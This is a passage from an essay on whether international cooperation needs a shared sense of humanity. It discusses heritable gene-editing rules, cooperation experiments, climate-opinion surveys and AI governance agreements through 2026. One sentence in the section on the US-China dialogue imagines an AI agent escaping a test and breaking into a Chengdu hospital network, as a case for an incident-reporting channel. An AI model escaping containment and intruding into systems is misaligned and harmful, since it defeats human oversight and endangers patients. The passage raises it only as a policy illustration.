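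Other scientists opposed the call. David Baltimore, who had chaired the 2015 summit, thought the word "moratorium" implied rigid rules that would be hard to relax as knowledge improved. Margaret Hamburg, who co-chaired a World Health Organization committee on the subject, doubted that a vague moratorium was the answer. Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, later argued that moratoria were too weak and that governments needed to regulate. Baltimore's and Doudna's objections both apply to a moratorium that is strictly worded but has no means of enforcement.

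No group of governments adopted the moratorium. Expert bodies also changed what they asked of society before the first clinical use:

| Year | Who set the condition | What had to happen in society |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Organisers of the first summit | Broad consensus about the proposed use |
| 2017 | US National Academies, in a report | Continuing public participation and input |
| 2018 | Organisers of the second summit | Attention to effects on society |
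| 2019 | Signatories of the moratorium call | Broad consensus within the country concerned |
| 2020 | Commission of American and British academies | Extensive public dialogue in the country concerned |
| 2023 | Organisers of the third summit | Completion of public discussion and policy debate |

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit recalled the 2015 condition (National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit on Human* (2018)), but did not repeat it among their own criteria and called instead for a pathway towards clinical trials. In London in 2023 the organisers still considered heritable editing unacceptable, partly because "societal discussion and policy debate" had not "been concluded", though a debate can conclude with half the public still opposed. Most of these bodies had therefore replaced agreement with consultation, which is easier to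 arrange and verify, and lets opponents be heard without giving them the power to block a decision.

### Similar national rules without a world treaty

In 2020 Baylis and three colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries on heritable editing in *The CRISPR Journal* and found relevant documents for 96. Of these, 70 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, and five more prohibited it with possible exceptions. None explicitly permitted it. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, still writes that 70 countries have laws against the practice. But Baylis and her colleagues also counted guidelines and treaties, so some of these prohibitions may be no easier to enforce than the Chinese guidelines that He Jiankui ignored.

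The agreement is still striking because no worldwide treaty required it. The Oviedo Convention accounts for some of the European bans. Elsewhere, governments facing the same evidence reached the same conclusion, and later ones could copy earlier ones, much as Finnemore and Sikkink would expect. Governments could do this without feeling that they belonged to one humanity.

Governments have also given up very little by prohibiting heritable editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and implant a healthy one. Editing offers most to couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease, and such couples are rare. Undark cites an estimate of fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. In a 2020 report, the American and British academies suggested that there might be up to 200 couples in India who were certain to pass on the blood disorder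 beta thalassaemia, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa who were certain to pass on sickle cell disease. A country that forbids heritable editing loses no trade and becomes no less safe. The survey is therefore good evidence that states can adopt similar rules without a political community, but weak evidence that they would keep rules that required them to give up more.

The harms would be greater if editing could make children healthier or more intelligent than others. Intelligence depends on many genes and much of a child's environment, so experts doubt that editing would raise it much. If it did, parents who disliked editing might still use it to keep their children from falling behind, and governments might feel the same pressure about their populations.

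### Who speaks for humanity

Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study how societies govern science, proposed a "global observatory" for gene editing in *Nature* in March 2018. They objected that experts had first decided that the main question was safety, and then invited the public to comment on uses the experts had already defined. For example, a disability group that doubts whether deafness is a disease needs to be heard before anyone lists deafness as a condition to prevent.

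The observatory would collect views from many countries and traditions, including those that scientific academies rarely consult. It would analyse where these views agree and conflict, and hold regular meetings, but it would not vote or license anything. Hurlbut and others have since set up a Global Observatory for Genome Editing, which held its own international summit in 2025. Hurlbut told Undark that individual customers should not settle the question raised by a technology that affects the whole species.

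Jasanoff and Hurlbut are right that twelve people in Washington could not speak for humanity, but neither can an observatory, which also has no procedure for ending a disagreement. They might answer that finding out what people disagree about has to come first. But gathering views could go on indefinitely, and the existing prohibitions would remain in place meanwhile. Supporters of the prohibitions may find this acceptable, but people who want treatment may see it as a refusal.

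Opponents of requiring consensus argue that it gives a veto to whoever is slowest to agree, and that patients suffer from the delay. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued along these lines in 2015, when he told bioethicists to get out of the way of research. A New York couple in NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy* (2026) illustrate what delay can mean for patients. Nicole Ezra has an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. After several rounds of IVF, she and her husband Asaf obtained one embryo without the mutation, but she lost the pregnancy. They have since invested in an embryo-editing company.

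Public opinion can also change after a technology arrives. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought making "test-tube babies" was against God's will. In 1978, the year the first such baby was born, more than half said they would use IVF if they needed it. Consensus might have been impossible until a healthy baby was born, so doctors could not have waited for it before trying IVF. However, IVF did not alter the genes of later generations, so doctors could have stopped offering it if the first children had been ill.

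Critics also warn that if careful laboratories wait for consensus, the first people to try the technology will be those who care least about consensus. He Jiankui's experiment fits this description. But the warning supports enforcing the prohibition, and supports dropping it only if enforcement is hopeless. The lawyer Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are loosest. Even a broad consensus in one country cannot prevent clinics from opening in another.

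### Companies and rules in 2026

Newer tools have weakened the safety objection. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. In June 2026 a group at Columbia University reported using it on early human embryos with much greater precision than older methods. The main remaining problem is that an edit may reach only some of an embryo's cells. Doctors can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo, so they could miss the faulty ones.

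Several companies now want to take gene editing into clinics. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about her plans for a company then called Manhattan Project, the first to announce that it would try to make gene-edited babies. It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and she started Origin Genomics. According to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*, she calls embryo editing a moral imperative and wants public funding for it. The article also mentions a July 2026 European survey in which more people supported embryo editing than opposed it. Tie rules out enhancement, but the co-founder of another company, Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that enhancement was the only real use for the technology.

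In private, some scientists are also more open to editing embryos than they will say in public, according to a column republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new molecular methods for reversing an edit undermine the case for prohibition (*Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026)). Reliable reversal would weaken one of the reasons given in 2015, that altered genes would be hard to remove from the population, but it would do less for a child whom an edit had already harmed.

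In May 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy also called for a ten-year international moratorium. The biologist Paul Knoepfler called for a temporary one after the Columbia results (Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*). In October 2026 Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued in the medical journal JAMA for standards backed by credible international oversight (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026)). No intergovernmental body has begun to negotiate such rules.

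National rules have moved in different directions. Armenia ratified the Oviedo Convention in October 2025. South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines set out conditions for heritable editing, and lawyers disagreed about whether an existing statute forbade it. In China, stricter regulations on early clinical trials, which concern the treatment of patients rather than embryos, took effect in May 2026. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* reports that a hospital's ethics committee had approved the trial on insufficient safety evidence. The case is also relevant to heritable editing, because a country with strict rules on it can still depend on local committees to notice a breach.

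The American prohibition depends on a provision of about a hundred words that Congress has added to spending bills every year for about a decade. It bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Hurlbut credits the provision with allowing time for discussion. It would lapse if Congress left it out once, which Tie hopes to persuade Congress to do. She says Origin will work only in the United States. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries that Baylis and her colleagues listed as prohibiting heritable editing with possible exceptions.

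## Whether people who identify with humanity cooperate more

A political community of all humanity would have to form among people as well as governments. Treaties are poor evidence of how people feel, because governments sign them for many other reasons. Psychologists and economists have therefore studied individuals directly, measuring how strongly they identify with humanity and whether those who identify strongly give up more for strangers in other countries.

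Hamer and colleagues (2026) describe identification with humanity as a sense of belonging to, and caring for, a group that includes all people. That covers much of what a global political community would need, but not the willingness to accept common decisions after losing a vote. None of the scales and experiments below measures that willingness.

### The six-country experiment

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Globalization and human cooperation* (2009), Buchan, Grimalda and colleagues recruited about 1,100 adults in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. These countries differ widely in their economic, social and political ties to the rest of the world.

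Each participant received ten tokens, each with the buying power of 50 US cents, and divided them among Personal, Local and World accounts. Four people from the same area shared the Local account. Those four and eight people from two other countries shared the World account. The researchers doubled the tokens in Local, tripled those in World, and divided each total equally among the people who shared the account. The table shows what happens to a single token.

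| Account | The giver gets back | Each other member gets | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1 | nothing | 1 |
| Local | 1/2 | 1/2 (three people) | 2 |
| World | 1/4 | 1/4 (eleven people) | 3 |

Suppose Elena, in Milan, keeps four tokens, puts three into Local and puts three into World. She has the 4 she kept and gets back 1.5 from Local and 0.75 from World. That makes 6.25 tokens, which is 3.75 fewer, or nearly two dollars less, than if she had kept all ten. Her contributions give each of her three neighbours 2.25 tokens and each of the eight foreigners 0.75. Each of the twelve players would end up with 10 tokens if they all kept everything, and with 30 if they all gave everything to World. But Elena loses three-quarters of a token on every token she gives to World, whatever the others do, so a selfish player gives nothing.

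Participants did not know who the others were or which countries they came from, and nobody could punish a player who kept everything. The game is therefore mainly evidence about compliance, the second of the three meanings of "must", because it tests whether people will do their part when they would gain by cheating and nobody can catch them.

After the game, participants reported how attached they felt to their local community, their country and the world as a whole, how strongly they defined themselves as members of each, and how close they felt to the other members. In *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*, Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023) compared people with the highest and lowest possible scores for the world, allowing for age, income, country and their other loyalties. Those with the highest score gave 1.77 more tokens to World than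 those with the lowest, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.99 to 2.55.

That difference is real, but it is between participants at opposite extremes. Someone who answered one step higher on each of the four-point questions would give only about 0.6 tokens more. If the 1.77 tokens would otherwise have stayed in the Personal account, giving them away cost the most committed participants about 66 cents.

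People who identify with the world may give more simply because they expect others to be generous. The same research team tested this in *Global social identity and global cooperation* (2011) and found that identification predicted giving even after they allowed for what each person expected from others. In the later analysis, expectations accounted for about 40 per cent of the link. People who identified strongly with the world also overestimated how much others would give to the World account, and their guesses were less accurate than other people's. Some of them might have given less if they had learned the real figures.

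Grimalda and colleagues also tested two other decisions, one with only a local account and one with a local and a national account. People who identified strongly with the world also gave more in these decisions, adding 1.34 tokens to the local account and 1.28 to the national one. Strong identification with the nation did not predict larger gifts to the national account, and was associated with smaller gifts to the local one. These results count against the fear that people who care about humanity neglect their neighbours. In South Korea and the United States, Buchan, Jeong and Ward (2017) found in *Local Reasons to Give Globally* that strong attachment to a local group can extend to the whole world. A global political community might therefore not have to compete with national ones for people's loyalty.

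The link between identifying with the world and giving to the World account varied by country. It was strongest in Iran and undetectable in Russia. The experiment had at most about 200 participants in each country, too few to explain these differences.

### Small stakes and the direction of cause

*The future of human cooperation*, a post for Cognition and Culture, questioned whether the 2009 experiment could settle an issue so large, and described the result in its subtitle as "some minuscule evidence". The most anyone could lose by giving everything to World was 7.5 tokens, or $3.75, whereas a country might lose jobs, tax revenue or a military advantage under a limit on advanced AI.

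How people play such games is also only loosely related to how they behave elsewhere. Grimalda and colleagues cite a review in which the average correlation was 0.14, which means that differences in play account for about 2 per cent of the differences in ordinary conduct. Still, some evidence comes from outside these games. In several studies, people who identified with humanity gave more of their own money to international charities.

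It is harder to establish that identifying with the world causes people to give more, because the researchers did not assign anyone a sense of identity and asked about it after the game. A generous upbringing could make people both feel close to the world and share their tokens. People who had just given to the World account may also have described themselves as attached to the world to seem consistent. Attempts to change identity have been discouraging so far. During the COVID-19 pandemic, members of the same research group prompted people to think about its global side, but this did not increase donations.

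Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2025), in *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, followed people over 20 rounds of an online game. They told participants that they belonged to a group of six called Allshire and, within it, to a group of three called Westville. The other three members of Allshire formed Eastburgh. In each round, players received one coin and could keep it, invest it in Allshire or invest it in Westville. If at least four of the six invested in Allshire, all six received two coins each. If at least two of the three invested in Westville, those three received two coins each. Before the first round and after every fifth, players showed how much they felt part of each group by dragging a circle marked "Me" towards that group's circle.

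Players who felt closer to Allshire than to Westville were more likely to invest in Allshire in the first round. A ten-point gap on the 100-point scale raised the odds by about a third. Players also felt closer to a group after it had reached its targets. This is some of the best individual-level support for the rules-first view, since a shared arrangement that worked brought its members closer together. But Allshire reached its target less often as the game went on, and players' attachment to it fell.

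Payoffs affected cooperation at least as much as players' attachment to Allshire did. When players could invest only in Allshire, they invested 68 per cent of the time. When Pilgrim and colleagues added the option of investing locally, the figure fell to 45 per cent. In a third version, they raised the reward for reaching Allshire's target from 2 coins to 2.5, and the figure rose to 61 per cent. Players in the second and third versions began with almost the same attachment to Allshire, so cooperation can rise without a stronger sense of community. This fits Barrett's account of the ozone treaties.

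Before the first round, players rated their closeness to Allshire, an invented place they had only just heard of, at about 90 out of 100. A high score on such a scale can mean very little. Allshire also had only six members, so each player's coin could easily decide the outcome, which is almost never true of one person among eight billion.

All of these players were Western. *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* reports two larger online experiments, with 11,063 people in the United States, China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan. When the researchers contacted participants again a few months later, fewer than a third took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

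### How many people identify with humanity

The most widely used measure comes from *All Humanity Is My Ingroup* (McFarland, Webb and Brown, 2012). Respondents answer each of its nine questions about people in their community, in their country and all over the world. *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* explains that one question asks how close respondents feel to each group, and another asks how often they use the word "we" for it. Some of the questions measure a bond with humanity, while others measure concern for it.

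A person who gives every group the highest rating may feel warmly towards everybody, or may tend to agree with survey questions. Some researchers therefore also calculate a "pure" score. They predict a person's answers about humanity from her answers about her community and country, then measure how far her actual answers are above or below the prediction. Someone who rates all three groups 5 would get a lower pure score than someone who rates her community and country 3 and humanity 5.

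Studies of people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust helped inspire research on identification with humanity. *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct* reports that the quality rescuers most often shared seems to have been a feeling of belonging to one human family. *Perceived parenting and identification with all humanity* reports that people who score high on a scale of such identification also tend to show more concern for others' suffering (a correlation of about 0.5) and less prejudice and authoritarianism (usually −0.3 to −0.6). These correlations suggest that the scale measures something real, but they also make it hard to separate identification from general kindness, which may be what makes people cooperate.

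How common the feeling appears to be depends on the question. Interviewers for the World Values Survey, which is repeated every few years in dozens of countries, used to ask people which geographical group they belonged to first of all. The political scientist Pippa Norris found that in the 1990s only about 15 per cent named their continent or the world. From 2005 interviewers instead asked whether people agreed that they saw themselves as world citizens, and most respondents in most countries agreed. The second question lets people claim more than one identity, so a proud Nigerian can also call herself a world citizen. As with the Eurobarometer question about feeling like an EU citizen, agreeing commits people to nothing and may mean little more than goodwill.

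### A willingness that people do not know they share

The economist Peter Andre and three colleagues asked almost 130,000 people whether they would contribute 1 per cent of their household's monthly income to fight global warming, and 69 per cent said they would. Their survey, described in the University of Bonn's *Global Climate Change Survey*, covered 125 countries that hold 92 per cent of the world's population. In the richest fifth of countries, the average was 62 per cent.

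The survey also asked people to guess how many others in their own country would say yes. The average guess was 43 per cent, 26 points too low, according to Our World in Data. People guessed too low in every country. In an interview in Evans (2024), *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'*, the economists said that most people were willing in 114 of the 125 countries, but that most people in 110 countries thought the willing were a minority.

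The gap matters because many people are what economists call conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to. For example, seven of ten neighbours might be willing to pay for repairs to a shared road if at least half of the ten paid. If all seven guess that only four would pay, none of them does, and the road goes unrepaired even though enough of them were willing. In Gilbert's terms, the seven have no joint commitment, because they have not told one another that they are willing. On this view, a declaration could be useful even if it changed nobody's values, because it would show people that others already shared them.

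The economists therefore recommended telling people how widespread the support was. Kevin Tiede and his colleagues have since tested this in Germany and the United States, as Milligan (2026) reports in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*. In one survey, 37 per cent of participants said they would give 1 per cent of their household income to the environmental charity WWF. When the researchers gave them the chance, 4 per cent did. Participants had guessed that 23 per cent of the others would donate, which was lower than the share who said they would but far higher than the share who did.

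In two further surveys, the researchers told some participants that 68 per cent of people were willing to give. More of these participants said they would give too, but the information had no obvious effect on how many donated. Tiede acknowledges that the test was hard, since people had little time to decide and could not choose the charity. They also had no assurance that anyone else would pay. A tax or treaty gives that assurance, so the 4 per cent may understate how many would accept a cost that fell on everyone.

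The low guesses may not need a special explanation either, because Tiede's group found that people overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones on many subjects. That makes it less likely that a world community already exists and only needs to be revealed. Respondents in the 125-country survey also guessed only about their fellow citizens, so the results don't show what Brazilians, for example, believe about Indians. Beliefs about people in other countries would matter more for a treaty.

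### The Global Assembly and opinion on AI rules

Surveys record what people think before they have discussed a question. In 2021 a group of foundations, universities and other bodies organised the Global Assembly to find out what people from around the world would conclude together. They picked 100 points on the map at random, favouring densely populated places, and asked local organisations near each point to list possible participants. From these lists they drew one person for each place. The assembly met online around the time of the UN climate talks in Glasgow, heard from scientists, and issued a declaration in December. It endorsed the Paris Agreement and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and called for large-scale environmental destruction to be made an international crime.

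The method gave a farmer in India the same chance of selection as a lawyer in London, which no meeting of diplomats does. But a random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points, and this one also depended on whom local groups listed and who agreed to take part. Because China and India hold over a third of the world's people, most countries had no member. The participants could say what 100 varied people thought after hearing the evidence, but nobody had elected them, and no one else had agreed to accept their conclusions. Their declaration is relevant to legitimacy because it shows that ordinary people from very different countries can deliberate together, though they did not have to share out any costs.

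Similar efforts now exist for AI. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, holds online "Global Dialogues" with about a thousand people at a time from dozens of countries, who answer questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers. The participants already use the internet and join research panels. Pollsters have also asked larger samples about rules for AI. Pew Research Center published an international survey in 2025, as did the University of Melbourne with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Two campaign groups, ControlAI in Britain and the Future of Life Institute in the United States, commissioned national surveys.

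| Sponsor | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Adults in 25 countries | Trust in various powers to regulate AI effectively | Median of 55% trust their own country, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Over 48,000 people in 47 countries | Who should regulate AI | 76% expect international laws |
| ControlAI | 2,344 adults in Britain | A ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
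| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults in the United States | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% say not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

Support for rules is broad, but respondents did not have to say whether they would still want a ban if it delayed medicines or let a rival country get ahead. The two campaign groups want strict limits on the most advanced AI, which is a reason to read their wording closely, and people can interpret "smarter-than-human" very differently. None of the questions in the table covered whether people would obey an international rule that their own government had voted against.

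Pew's figures are the most relevant to a treaty. People mostly trust their own governments to regulate AI, but far fewer trust the United States or China, whose companies build most of the leading systems. A treaty that depended on trust in those two governments would start at a disadvantage, but inspections that other countries could follow would reduce that dependence.

### From citizens to governments

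Even reliable findings about individuals would not show what states will adopt. In the 125-country survey, 89 per cent of people wanted their national government to do more about climate change, yet governments left the climate talks in Antalya without an overall deal. Surveys count everyone equally, but governments pay more attention to people who feel strongly, vote on the issue or own the affected industries, and many people live under governments they cannot vote out. Voters may also want a treaty but care more about the price of fuel.

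Governments have also signed treaties without waiting for their citizens to identify with humanity. Public worry about fallout helped bring about the 1963 test ban, but American parents could want fallout kept out of their children's milk without feeling any tie to Soviet families.

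## What governments have agreed on artificial intelligence so far

Since 2019, governments have adopted principles, declarations and resolutions on AI without first forming a global political community. Some had the support of every UN member. Nearly all of the texts are non-binding, and none limits how capable an AI system may become.

| Text | Who accepted it | Notable absences | Legal force | What followed |
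|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (May 2019) | 42 countries, including the United States | China and Russia | Non-binding | The EU and the Council of Europe drew on the OECD's definition of AI |
| UNESCO recommendation (November 2021) | UNESCO's 193 members | The United States, then outside UNESCO | Non-binding | Dozens of countries assessed their own laws and institutions |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia | Non-binding | An international scientific report and more summits |
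| Two General Assembly resolutions (March and July 2024) | UN members, by consensus | None | Non-binding | No new body or duty |
| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | UN members, without a vote | None | Non-binding | A UN scientific panel and a Global Dialogue |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Signatories include Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan and the EU | China and Russia | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Needs five ratifications |
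| Paris statement (February 2025) | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Non-binding | A foundation for public-interest AI with $400 million to start |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Russia's position aside, few large AI powers | Non-binding | Voluntary schemes for sharing tools and knowledge |
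| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement (July 2026) | 29 countries, including China and Russia | Most UN members | Founds an organisation | Headquarters in Shanghai |

The United States and China were both able to accept the Bletchley Declaration, the UN texts of 2024 and the New Delhi declaration partly because these texts required very little of them. The United States drafted the General Assembly resolution of March 2024, on safe and trustworthy AI for development, and China drafted the July resolution, on helping poorer countries build skills. Each country let the other's resolution pass.

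UNESCO's recommendation comes closest to describing a global community. It says that every human belongs to a greater whole, and that peaceful societies need an uncalculated bond of solidarity. It also says that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or social scoring. China adopted the recommendation along with the other members, but its police have continued to use facial recognition on a very large scale. UNESCO can ask governments to report on their progress but can't penalise them.

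The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has influenced AI law through its definition of an AI system. Lawmakers need such a definition before they can regulate AI, and the EU and the Council of Europe both based theirs on the OECD's. This made their laws more alike without requiring a shared sense of political community.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the main attempt at a binding treaty. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan, and opened it for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. It takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members. At the end of 2025 it still lacked those ratifications, so it was not in force.

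Parties to the convention must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights. For private companies, each government may either apply the convention's rules or address the risks by other means. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. These exceptions made it easier for more countries to sign, but they exempt some of the uses that rival governments fear most.

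### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in England, governments warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They backed an international scientific report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio later led. That week, Britain and the United States also announced institutes to test advanced models. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

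The two governments' institutes are the clearest change in conduct connected with any of the summits. However, both governments had planned them before the declaration, so the summit may only have set a deadline for announcing them. The institutes also depended on companies' cooperation and could not forbid a release.

Later summits had some of the same participants but a different focus. In Seoul in May 2024, China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement on AI safety. The Paris statement of February 2025 gave more attention to access, jobs and energy use. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and his government refused to sign. Britain also refused, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Two close allies therefore rejected, for very different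 reasons, a statement that China signed. This is hard to explain by the degree of political community among the three.

The United States did sign the declaration in New Delhi a year later, but Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He had told the UN Security Council the same thing in September 2025, when he objected to international bodies asserting central control. The United States could still sign the declaration because it was not binding.

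### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact, UN members promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments. In August 2025, they adopted by consensus General Assembly resolution 79/325, which set out how both would work. Both deal only with non-military AI.

EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that the UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates and that they serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, which can advise governments but cannot inspect laboratories. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. In its preliminary report that summer, the panel warned that current safeguards could not keep pace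 with AI's capabilities.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), which calls the Dialogue the first universal forum on AI governance under a General Assembly mandate. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired it, hoped for AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the signing of the UN Charter.

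Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants at the conference called for an inclusive governance system and a move from abstract ethics to practice. Governments did not negotiate a treaty, and resolution 79/325 had not asked them to. They are due to meet again in New York in May 2027.

During the preparations for the Dialogue, participants disagreed about its purpose. Among the more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. This is a problem for anyone who hopes universal membership will lead to strict limits, because many of the governments taking part mainly wanted more access to the technology. It might also be an opportunity, since richer countries could offer access to poorer ones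 that accept limits, much as they paid poorer countries to replace CFCs.

The EJIL: Talk! article also found a division over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them in their statements, while the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not. Japan didn't mention them either, but it has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, so leaving human rights out of a short speech is weak evidence that a government rejects them.

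*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told a Geneva audience that finding universal agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" and that governments could not build the UN again today. The same week, the UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission to widen access and build trust rather than to regulate. It has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia and Microsoft. Critics objected that it had no members from civil society or universities.

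### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Ten days after the Dialogue opened, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to the official account of the ceremony in EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). They committed the organisation to promoting international cooperation on AI "for the benefit of all humanity".

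WAICO's founders make up about 15 per cent of the UN's members, but China's state news agency headlined its report *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. In the report, President Xi Jinping presents it as an answer to the call of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended, said all humanity must shape a technology that will shape its future.

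WAICO may still become useful to countries that have little influence elsewhere. Its published aims concern cooperation and healthy development, and they do not require members to stop building or using any kind of AI. The signing therefore shows that states will join an AI organisation without a global political community, but it does not show whether they would obey one against their own interests.

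### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have also begun to discuss it directly. Their officials held talks in September 2026, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November.

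Neither president described this as a step towards common limits. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the dialogue should help the two countries avoid misunderstandings and share methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

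If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a hospital network in Chengdu, an immediate warning from Washington would make Chinese officials less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. But two days before the two countries' leaders met again, their governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel for such warnings or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

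The channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Those governments did not trust each other either, but both wanted to avoid an accidental war. The channel fits the accommodation view well because each side gains from it and neither has to give up any AI system.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the wider meeting that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. The Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days earlier, the United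 States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

On 20 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Under the narrower version, an officer could launch an operation with 200 drones that choose their own targets, and no human would have to approve any of the strikes.

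### The talks on autonomous weapons

Drones like these are the subject of the longest-running negotiations on military AI. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if a person decides when it fires, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI at all.

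The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so anyone attacking with them must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Campaigners want additional rules because they doubt that a machine can make these judgments, and because it may be unclear whom to hold responsible when it gets them wrong. They propose banning autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restricting the rest.

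A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover every military use of AI. Journalists have reported that the Israeli army used systems called Lavender and The Gospel to help identify targets in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) distinguishes such systems from autonomous weapons because people still decide whether to attack. It also warns that operators may approve a computer's suggestions automatically, in which case human control would be mostly nominal.

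States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Protocols to the convention deal with particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use autonomous weapons. At their 2021 review conference they failed to agree to negotiate a protocol on these weapons. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to the agenda of an expert meeting, and delegates had to talk informally instead.

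On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted by consensus a report containing elements for a possible instrument, but they did not decide whether the instrument should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the next review conference, in Geneva that November, begin negotiations. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a mandate of only one year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

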